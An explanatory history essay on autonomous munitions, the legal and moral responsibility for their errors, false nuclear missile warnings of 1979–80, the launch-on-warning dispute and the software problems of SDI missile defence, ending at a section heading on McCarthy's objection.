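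### How a seeker recognises a target

Munitions could work in more structured conditions, because a designer could choose a kind of target that was easy to recognise and a place that contained little else. A weapon's seeker detects a target by its signature, the pattern of energy it gives off or reflects, such as the noise of a submarine, the heat of a tank's engine or the pulses of a radar.

To identify a radar, the seeker might measure the signal's frequency and pulse rate. Suppose its memory holds a pattern of 3,000 megahertz and 1,000 pulses per second, with a tolerance of 50 megahertz and 20 pulses per second. A signal at 3,020 megahertz and 990 pulses per second is within both tolerances, so the weapon attacks. A signal at 2,800 megahertz doesn't match, whatever its pulse rate. Real seekers worked on the same principle but used more measurements and more elaborate comparisons.

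The designer has to decide how wide the tolerance should be. Equipment drifts, weather distorts signals and an enemy will alter his settings if he can, so a narrow tolerance misses real targets. A wide one accepts things that merely resemble them. If a seeker accepts a share *h* of the tanks in an area and a share *f* of the other vehicles, and attacks everything it accepts, then

share of attacks on the wrong vehicle = *f* × other vehicles ÷ (*h* × tanks + *f* × other vehicles)

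The table uses invented numbers for two seekers in two places:

| Seeker | Battlefield: 10 tanks, 40 other vehicles | Road: 2 tanks, 48 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Wide tolerance (accepts 90% of tanks, 10% of others) | 31% of attacks wrong | 73% of attacks wrong |
| Narrow tolerance (accepts 60% of tanks, 2% of others) | 12% of attacks wrong | 44% of attacks wrong |

The seeker with the wide tolerance has the same *h* and *f* in both places, but on the road nearly three in four of its attacks hit something other than a tank because there are so few tanks there. An officer therefore cannot use a figure from the test range to predict how many of his attacks will go wrong unless he also knows what is in the area. Narrowing the tolerance reduces these mistakes, but the weapon then fails to attack four tanks in ten.

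Even a perfect seeker would recognise only a type of object, not which side owns it. In DARPA's story about the radar that lost four aircraft, both sides owned the same model of radar. A missile programmed to attack that model would have been as dangerous to friendly radars as to enemy ones.

### A mine, a missile and a shell

DARPA already counted some "smart" munitions and cruise missiles as autonomous systems, and it hoped Strategic Computing would lead to "more adaptive, predatory forms of terminal homing", meaning guidance in the last stage of a weapon's flight. Three American weapons of the period show how much the word "autonomous" could cover.

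CAPTOR was a Navy anti-submarine mine that found its own targets. Tacit Rainbow was a small jet-powered missile for attacking air defence radars. An aircraft would release it towards an area chosen beforehand, where it would circle until a radar of the right type switched on, then dive at the radar. If the radar switched off, the missile could go back to circling. The Pentagon cancelled Tacit Rainbow in 1991, before it entered service. SADARM, short for "sense and destroy armor", was an artillery shell that released two submunitions on parachutes. Each spun as it fell, scanning the ground with radar and heat sensors, and fired a metal slug at any armoured vehicle it detected.

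| Weapon | A person chose | The weapon chose | Time from launch to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Where to lay the mine | Which submarine to attack | Up to months |
| Tacit Rainbow | The area and the types of radar | Which radar to attack, and when | As long as the fuel lasted |
| SADARM | Where to aim the shell | Which vehicle to attack | A minute or two |

Tacit Rainbow, like CAPTOR, ranks among the weapons with the least human control, because its crew would have released it without selecting a particular radar. Human control over SADARM depends on how gunners used it. If an observer saw a column of tanks and called for fire on it, a person had chosen the group and the submunitions only picked vehicles within it. If the gunners fired at a crossroads because tanks might be there, the submunitions selected the targets.

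*History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, a website by Stanford students, reports that a contributor named Roth published a different scale in CPSR's newsletter, ranking weapons by how they were operated. The scale ran from direct control through remote control and fixed programs to "structured control", in which a machine reacts in a simple way to what its sensors detect. CAPTOR would fit structured control, which Roth placed short of true autonomy. His scale measures a machine's sophistication, but even a crude machine can select whom it kills without a human decision.

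### Sparing crews and stopping many

The simplest argument for such weapons is that they reduce the danger to crews. A pilot who attacks a radar must usually fly within range of the missiles it guides, and Tacit Rainbow would have circled there in the pilot's place. General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, expected the public to applaud developments that would "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". *Arguments For*, another page by the Stanford students, takes the quotation from an article by Gary Chapman in the CPSR newsletter. The 1991 master plan made a similar point, that the Gulf War had set a new standard for how few casualties Americans would accept.

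A weapon that finds its own target also needs no data link, so the enemy has no link to jam and nobody gives away his position by transmitting instructions. The weapon does not have to wait for an operator's attention either, so twenty submunitions over a tank column can all search at once. In the earlier example of a ship under attack by 20 missiles, by contrast, the shortage of firing channels and the time needed for approvals limited the number of shots.

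Submunitions without a link resist jamming, but they lose some of the advantage of numbers because they cannot divide the targets among themselves. If each of 20 submunitions picks one of 20 tanks at random and never misses, some will pick the same tank, and on average they will destroy only about 13. That is still an impressive result for ten artillery shells, and it explains why the idea attracted NATO officers who faced more Soviet tanks than they could count on stopping.

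Supporters also hoped that a small number of smart weapons could replace a larger number of soldiers. According to *robots in warfare*, reproduced from the magazine *Armada International*, earlier improvements in equipment had made each soldier more effective but required more skilled maintenance workers, who were scarce. Military planners turned to robots partly to solve this problem. Robot vehicles also need mechanics, but sealed shells need far fewer, so the argument is stronger for munitions than for vehicles.

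Perhaps the best argument for submunitions that find their own targets is that they may kill fewer bystanders than ordinary artillery, even if some hit the wrong vehicle. A commander may have to fire hundreds of artillery shells to stop a tank column, and these will hit anyone in the area. A few submunitions could stop the column while striking only objects that resemble tanks. Anyone who objects to the seeker's errors has to compare them with the harm from the weapon the commander would otherwise use.

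### Civilians and surrender

The laws of war require attackers to make judgements that a seeker of the 1980s could not make, though they do not require a weapon to be free of error. Attackers must direct their fire at combatants and military objects, and must not launch attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, they must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

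The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet with a weapon promoted for having no data link. If an officer launches a Tacit Rainbow at an air defence site and learns ten minutes later that the enemy has handed the radar over to a civilian airport, he knows the attack would be wrong but cannot stop it. He could not recall an ordinary shell either, but it would land within a minute or so.

Telling soldiers from civilians is hardest on land. CAPTOR searched for submarines, which civilians hardly ever operate, and Tacit Rainbow searched for radars, which civilians sometimes operate. SADARM searched for armoured vehicles, which are usually military. A weapon that targeted individual people would have to distinguish fighters who wear no uniform from civilians who carry guns for protection, and designers in the 1980s had no signature for this difference.

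Better technology has since weakened part of the objection. Modern image-recognition software can distinguish a tank from a bus far more reliably than a 1980s seeker could. But whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep depends on his intentions and on recent events in the area, which may not be visible in a picture. If someone supplies that context, a current AI model can use much more of it than a template can, but a small weapon flying alone without a data link may not have it.

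Surrender is a separate difficulty because it turns a legitimate target into a protected person. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered. A tank crew might stop, turn the gun backwards and climb out with their hands up, but a submunition overhead would still detect the same hot engine and metal hull.

A designer could program a weapon to treat a backward-pointing gun as a sign of surrender and spare the tank, but enemy crews would soon learn to drive into battle that way. People can also fall for a false surrender, but they can watch what the crew does next or move to a safer position and wait, while a falling submunition has only a few seconds. An unguided shell would also kill the crew, and artillerymen have never had to offer every target a chance to surrender. Difficulty recognizing a real surrender matters more for a weapon that stays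 in the area for hours, because it may encounter people who gave up long after its launch.

### Who answers for a wrong kill

After teaching a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, Beusmans and Wieckert (1989) argued in *Computing, research, and war* that computer professionals exercise power through what they build and therefore have a responsibility to society. They wanted the subject taught and debated openly, but did not think this responsibility obliged anyone to refuse military money. One of their students admitted not having realised how much advances in technology mattered to the military.

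*History & Development of Autonomous Weapons* summarises the position that the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon and the operator who decides to use it must remain responsible for it. The weapon's designers must also accept responsibility, because they built in the knowledge of what a target looks like and how to find it. Calling a weapon autonomous should not let any of these people blame the computer.

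A common reply to critics is that none of this is new, because whoever launches the weapon is responsible for what it does, just as a gunner is responsible for a shell. This argument works well in simple cases. If an officer knows a road is full of refugees and fires SADARM at it anyway, the seeker's mistakes do not excuse him, because he could have predicted them.

It works less well if the officer has the wrong information about the weapon. Suppose the manual lists a seeker as accepting 90 per cent of tanks and 2 per cent of other vehicles, but the true figure for other vehicles is 10 per cent. An officer using the seeker on the battlefield in the table would expect about one attack in 12 to be on a vehicle other than a tank, but the real proportion would be almost one in three. He may have been perfectly careful. Most of the blame belongs to whoever tested the seeker badly or approved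 it too early, and punishing the officer would do nothing to prevent the next error.

The reply is also harder to defend when circumstances change after launch. An officer who releases a Tacit Rainbow ten minutes before an unexpected ceasefire has done nothing wrong. If it destroys a radar and kills the crew after the fighting has stopped, he caused the deaths but could not have foreseen or prevented them. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so a court may find nobody guilty. This can also happen with ordinary weapons, and the officer's government may still owe compensation. But the longer a weapon searches on its own, the more often its owner can truthfully say he did not know that circumstances had changed.

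Responsibility therefore stays with the person who launches the weapon only if he knows how often it makes mistakes, knows what is in the area, and can expect neither to change before it attacks. The designer usually knows more about the seeker and the officer more about the road, so neither can work out the share of wrong attacks without the other's figures. Beusmans and Wieckert were right to include the designers among those responsible, but dividing responsibility lets everyone involved blame someone else. An armed force can reduce this risk by making specific people sign for the test results, the permitted area and the time limit on the search.

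CAPTOR could meet these conditions for months in the deep sea, but a weapon searching for trucks along a busy road might stop meeting them within minutes.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon adopted some of this reasoning as policy in November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also call for realistic testing and for senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

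The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer may exercise the "appropriate" judgement beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. Whether this advance delegation is acceptable depends on the same facts about the seeker and the surroundings.

If the directive were applied to the weapons of the 1980s, TMAP would cause little difficulty, since a soldier aimed and fired its weapons. SADARM would count as semi-autonomous when gunners fired it at a column that an observer had selected. Tacit Rainbow would probably need approval from senior officials. The directive excludes mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR, even though few weapons of the time acted for so long without human involvement.

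Some Army engineers have described a stricter standard. In Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, Testa, an official in the Army's remote weapons branch at Picatinny Arsenal, says armed ground robots "will always require" a person to supervise the aim, the choice of target and the moment of firing. TMAP had a similar arrangement before Congress removed its weapons.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its member states agreed in Geneva to work on international rules, with 2028 as the target date.

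News organisations disagreed about how much this achieved. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as a step towards an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the effort as stalled. Both descriptions are partly right. The states now have a deadline, but as Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) explains, the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding text.

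Most states wanted a binding agreement. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Her headline repeats the principle that Beusmans and Wieckert defended in 1989. Few governments would dispute it, but it does not settle which people should answer for an attack, or how long a weapon may search before nobody can reasonably be held responsible. The negotiators have until 2028 to agree on a text and have not decided whether it will be binding.

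## False missile warnings and the dispute over launch on warning

A false report of a nuclear attack could have led the United States to start a nuclear war, a far greater danger than the loss of a few vehicles to a mistake by a robot scout or self-targeting shell. Officials would have had only minutes to notice the error, and fewer if the government meant to fire its own missiles before the Soviet ones landed.

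Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, defined launch on warning as firing retaliatory missiles when sensors indicate that enemy missiles are on the way, before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming that it happened. Some writers use "launch under attack" for the same policy, and others use it for a version that waits for stronger evidence.

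Launch on warning appealed to planners because land-based missiles sat in silos at known positions, and Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. By Borning's figures, a newer Soviet missile could land half its warheads within about 350 metres of the target, compared with 1,400 metres for an older one. If the United States launched its Minuteman missiles, its main land-based force, before the Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos. Submarines at sea were safe from such an attack and could retaliate later, but American doctrine required bombers, submarines and land-based missiles all to be able to retaliate.

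### Thirty minutes, less seven

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Satellites could detect the heat of its engine almost at once, giving 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missile about halfway through its flight. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1975 estimate that Minuteman missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them.

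| | Relying on satellites | Waiting for radar |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the first warhead lands | 25–30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| From the president's decision until the missiles are clear | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Left to check the warning, reach the president and decide | 18–23 minutes | 8 minutes |

Officers would use some of those eight minutes to confer and reach the president by telephone. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, which fits this calculation.

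Missiles from submarines could arrive much sooner than land-based missiles. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Minuteman missiles needed more time than that to launch and escape an attack.

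Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so the same natural event is unlikely to cause a false warning from both. But the table also shows that waiting for the radars uses up at least ten minutes. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that would rely on satellites alone. It would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles unarmed, and a coded command could arm them in flight. He calculated that random noise would almost never reproduce the code.

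Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because many other things could go wrong. Garwin's plan gave up the second kind of sensor, and the Soviet Union might respond to 50 approaching missiles by launching its own.

### A test that looked like an attack

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the warning data at a centre inside a mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon, to a backup command post and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979 all of them received signs of a mass attack.

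*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that a simulated attack, intended for testing, had entered the live system, causing NORAD's display to show more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. During the alert, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him aboard.

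Later accounts differ from Brown's. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the readiness of the nuclear forces. The headline of another National Security Archive publication is harder to reconcile with Brown's memo. It states that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If so, NORAD was still wrong at least two minutes after the conference had, in Brown's account, settled the matter. Brown was reporting on his own department's system, which is a reason not to rely on his version alone.

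The press blamed the false warning on someone loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because test software had moved into the regular warning display and NORAD could not reproduce exactly how. The Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without notifying the other command posts. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, said it expected the site to prevent a repeat.

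### The 46-cent chip

The next failure began with a six-second flicker on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Nobody took any action. Brown described what followed on 3 June in a memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and the number soon jumps to 200 |
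| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | Officers end their emergency conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explained that SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the emergency procedure was already under way.

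Borning wrote that officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, which may have been the length of the conference alone. Brown's memo, written within days, is probably the better guide to the whole incident. By his account, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, but SAC took 33 minutes to stand down, slightly longer than a real missile would have needed to arrive.

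Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the computer was then putting 2s where there should have been zeros.

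NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so the staff there could not see what they were sending.

A simple check would have caught the error. For example, the sender could add up the digits in the missile count and put the total at the end of the message. A count of 000 gives a total of 0. If a faulty chip then changes the count to 200, the digits add up to 2 but the total in the message is still 0, so the receiving computer rejects the message. Borning called the lack of any such check a grave oversight.

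NORAD kept the equipment running in the same arrangement to find the fault and added a new program that was supposed to block false data. The fault returned on 6 June, the program failed to block the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

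NORAD later changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

### What a record of caught errors can show

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the computer's errors and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown had drawn the same lesson in 1979. This view has considerable merit, since starting a bomber's engines protects it from attack without committing anyone to war, and Borning agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. But Brown privately told Carter after the June alerts that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might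 cause someone to ignore a real one.

From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four warnings reached the next level, which brought in more senior officers. Three were false, caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979, the test data in November and the faulty chip in June 1980. The fourth concerned real Soviet training launches. Officers never called the highest conference, which would have included the president.

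Catching three false alarms in a row is weak evidence of a very low error rate. If officers had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a serious false alarm for a real attack and passing it to the president, they would still catch three in a row 73 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, they would do so 97 per cent of the time.

The difference matters a great deal over a longer period. Three serious false alarms in 18 months is a rate of two a year, or 40 in 20 years. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

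1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At 10 per cent it is more than 98 per cent. A president who received the false report might still refuse to launch, but the record contains no evidence of how a president would respond, because no such report ever reached one.

Borning, like the CPSR reviewers, credited the good record to the time people had to notice that a computer was malfunctioning. Launch on warning would shorten that time. A military thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack.

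This argument needs some qualification. Officers found the decisive clue within about a minute in November 1979 and had it from the start in June 1980, so even the eight minutes in the table would have been enough. Anyone who checked the sensors could see that something was wrong, because both errors arose later in the warning system.

An error in the sensors themselves is more dangerous. On 5 October 1960 a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Thompson wrote in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that the Canadian officer in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. That is about twice the time a launch-on-warning policy would leave after a radar warning. Satellites later made such an error easier to catch, provided that people waited for both radar and satellite evidence.

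Officers also judged these warnings in peacetime, when a sudden Soviet attack seemed unlikely. Borning recounts a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations. But General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

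In a crisis, each side may also react to the other's precautions. Soviet officers who detected American bombers starting their engines might have alerted their own forces, which would have given American officers a real reason for alarm. Pentagon officials reported no such response in June 1980. When reporters asked whether a future false alert might cause one, an assistant defense secretary replied, "I'm going to duck that question".

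### Another moonrise

Thompson, writing with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, argued that no expert system could be reliable enough to check warnings that people cannot check in time, even with perfect hardware and a program that did exactly what its designers had specified. CPSR also argued that nobody can list every relevant situation in advance.

Thompson gives the example of a program that bills customers for unpaid units of electricity or gas. If a customer has used no more units, the program sends a bill for £0.00. It has followed its rule correctly, but the designers forgot this case. The company can apologise and add an exception, and after enough complaints the program will work well. A launch-on-warning system cannot be improved through such mistakes, because a serious one might leave nobody to correct it. Simulated attacks are a poor substitute for real errors, since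 designers can only simulate what they have thought of.

The history of false warnings supports this argument. Each remedy was sensible, but the next serious error had a different cause. Programming the system to account for the moon would not have kept test data out of the live display, and separating the test computer did not protect against a faulty chip.

Thompson went too far in concluding that reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible "not ever". A machine only has to make fewer mistakes than people do, and modern AI no longer depends entirely on written rules. Testing such a system is still difficult because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

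Another solution, proposed by former Minuteman launch officer Bruce Blair, is to remove the deadline by having the United States withhold any nuclear response for 24 hours after an attack. Most false warnings would be recognized as false long before then. Submarines could survive that long, but Borning was unsure whether the president's communications with them would.

### The president or the computer

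Officials consistently said that a launch would require human approval. Hart and Goldwater wrote that only trained personnel could order action in response to a warning, and Brown assured Carter that the design left "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

The government was less clear about how quickly that person might act. In a directive published by the National Security Archive, President Reagan ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but he also wanted to leave Soviet planners uncertain about the US response. Blair testified that the forces were in practice "operationally geared for launch on warning". Odom had wanted to cancel the option in 1979, partly because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. Another critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes but thought "he shouldn't,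 as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, with CPSR's support. He asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in 1984 because it raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

*Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the transcript of Johnson's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, sets out two claims against launch on warning. The first was that a launch caused by a false warning would start a war without Congress, and the second was that the policy unlawfully delegated the president's power to a computer. Johnson's lawyer said that Congress could cure the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second.

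The government's lawyer answered that the court was not there to decide whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that presidents could commit forces to limited conflicts. When he described a nuclear launch as limited in time, a judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." The lawyer also argued that Congress was paying for the equipment.

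When one judge asked whether a president in 1940 would have needed Congress's permission to intercept enemy bombers over American soil, the lawyer said no. That example weakens Johnson's first claim when the attack is real, but not when the warning is false, because then there is no attack to repel. His second claim depended on how much people would really decide. A president with three minutes, like a pilot with three seconds, would have little chance to check the computers' results, so Johnson had reason to doubt how much judgement the decision would involve.

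The appeal court upheld the dismissal that November on different grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Uncertainty about the policy, which was supposed to deter the Soviet Union, also made it harder for an American citizen to challenge the policy in court.

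Johnson sued again, this time complaining that Weinberger was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He lost that appeal too. Beezer (1988) wrote for the court in *Johnson v. Weinberger* that Johnson lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The court considered the harm he feared speculative and "pervasively shared", and said his knowledge of computers gave him no special right to sue. It suggested that he take such complaints to Congress and the president, and did not rule on whether launch on warning was lawful.

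## Computer control of missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". In the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), planners wanted to shoot down Soviet missiles and warheads at every stage of their half-hour flight, partly with weapons in orbit. A defence that attacked missiles while they were still climbing would have to fire within a few minutes, about as long as officers had to check the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

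The claim that battles had become too fast for people was stronger for SDI than for any other American project of the decade. An interceptor launched a minute late would probably miss, while a fleet staff could take an extra hour and still produce a useful plan.

### Two to three minutes

A missile is easiest to find and destroy during its boost phase, while its engine is burning. It is then hot, large and fragile, and it still carries all its warheads. Donald Latham of the Pentagon told the 1984 symposium covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the defence would have to act within two to three minutes of lift-off. He expected it to be "almost automatic". It would also have to avoid attacking friendly rockets, and American forces already had to assess about 500 launches a year around the world.

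A rough calculation shows what a pause for thought would cost. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 30 seconds to confirm the launch, and interceptors fly at 8 km a second. An interceptor can reach the missile in time if it starts within this distance:

reach = 8 km/s × (burn time − 30 seconds − time spent deciding)

| Time spent deciding | Reach, 180-second burn | Area covered, compared with no delay | Reach, 90-second burn |
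|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 km | 100% | 480 km |
| 30 seconds | 960 km | 64% | 240 km |
| 60 seconds | 720 km | 36% | 0 km |

Taking a minute to decide cuts the area that each satellite can protect to about a third, so the defence needs nearly three times as many satellites. Up to a point, a government can therefore gain time to decide by deploying more satellites. But the Soviet Union could eliminate that time by building missiles that burned faster, and American planners expected it to do so.

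### From launch to interception

Latham described separate battle managers for the boost phase, the coast through space and re-entry, with another above them to set the overall strategy. Each would be mostly software. *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, set out what these programs would have to do.

To detect a launch, a missile defence satellite would look for hot exhaust and compare several scans to avoid mistaking sunlight on a cloud for a missile. The software would then predict the missile's path. An interceptor flying at 8 km a second takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 km. A warhead travels about 1,750 km in that time, so the program has to aim ahead of it.

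The defence would next have to distinguish warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere a light balloon coasts along the same path as a heavy warhead, and the Soviet Union might release hundreds of thousands of decoys. Sensors might measure how far a missile's upper stage recoiled as it released each object, or how much each object slowed in a cloud of dust. Air resistance would eventually separate the heavy objects from the light ones, but by then the defence might have only 40 seconds left.

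Assigning weapons to targets could matter as much as the weapons themselves. In one Office of Technology Assessment example, 2,000 warheads are approaching 1,000 American sites. Half the sites face one warhead each and half face three. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it intercepts warheads at random, about 312 sites survive. If it knows where every warhead is going, it can save the 500 sites that face one warhead and use its other 500 interceptors to save 166 of the rest, for a total of 666.

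After each shot, the software would have to assess whether the warhead had been destroyed. A mistake would either waste another interceptor on a destroyed warhead or leave a surviving one with no further shots fired at it. Finally, the software would hand over the surviving warheads to the next layer of the defence, matching its tracks with those from different sensors while satellites moved out of range and came under enemy attack.

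Latham said little work had been done on the middle layer and "certainly nothing on boost-phase". He also thought a test with one interceptor and one missile would be meaningless, because the difficulty was handling many of each at once.

### Tsongas, Biden and the president

In April 1984, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked who would decide to fire. Officials including Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to act before the president could decide. When Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision-making process, Keyworth said that he certainly hadn't.

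Senator Joseph Biden feared that a system error might provoke a real Soviet attack. When he began a question by supposing that the president had made a mistake, Cooper interrupted to say that technology might make such a mistake impossible. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Cooper's suggestion was a poor answer, because a computer can stop a president's mistakes only if it can judge better than the president whether an attack is real. The senators also wanted to know both whether the machine would make errors and whether it should have the authority to shoot even if errors were rare. For the next few years, computer scientists argued mostly about the first question.

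### Parnas resigns

David Parnas, a software engineering specialist, had helped develop programs for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the SDI organisation on computing for battle management, and resigned on 28 June. The New York Times (1985) reported his view that scientists had a duty to admit they had "no technological magic" to offer the president. He did not object to weapons research in general, which made him harder to dismiss than CPSR's members.

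Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, started from the premise that testing reveals less about a program than about most other engineered things. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 15, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the strain. But a program that copes with ten targets and with 20 may fail at 16, perhaps because that number fills some part of its memory. There are also far too many possible situations to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that checking a calculator's addition of two eight-digit numbers, at one sum a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

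Programmers nevertheless produce reliable software. Parnas wrote that they do it by trial and error, testing a program under realistic conditions, releasing it and correcting what goes wrong. He knew that the Navy had sent programmers to ships by helicopter, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

He thought missile defence ruled out this method at every stage. The designers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could hold a realistic test without something close to a nuclear war. The battle would be over before anyone could find and correct an error. Parts of the system would fail under attack, nobody could predict which, and the remaining computers would still have to meet every deadline.

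Parnas expected little help from AI. An expert system needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. The builders of such systems also added a new rule whenever an old one failed, which in his experience produced programs whose behaviour nobody could predict. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office was more hopeful. Quoted by Neumann (1985) in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, he said that "a human programmer can't do this" and that AI would have to write and debug the software.

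### What a proof can prove

Mathematical proof was another possible substitute for testing. A mathematician can sometimes prove that a program will always do what its specification requires. But Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long, and one Air Force laboratory estimated that SDI would need more than 24 million lines. He also knew of no realistic method for proving that a program would work on partly destroyed equipment.

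Better techniques might remove both of these limits, but they would not remove one that Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, identified in his 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness*. He pointed out that a proof compares a program with its specification, which people write from a simplified model of the world, so the proof cannot show that the model is right.

Suppose the specification defines any object heavier than 100 kg as a warhead. A proof can guarantee that the program will shoot at every such object its sensors report and ignore everything lighter. If Soviet engineers then put 100 kg of ballast in their decoys, the program will waste interceptors on them while still meeting its specification. The radar that reported the rising moon as a missile attack in 1960 had the same kind of fault, because its designers had left the moon out of their model.

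Frederick Brooks, who had criticised DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, agreed. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes him as writing that the hardest part of the work is producing a complete and consistent specification. For missile defence, part of that specification depended on what the enemy did.

### McCarthy's objection

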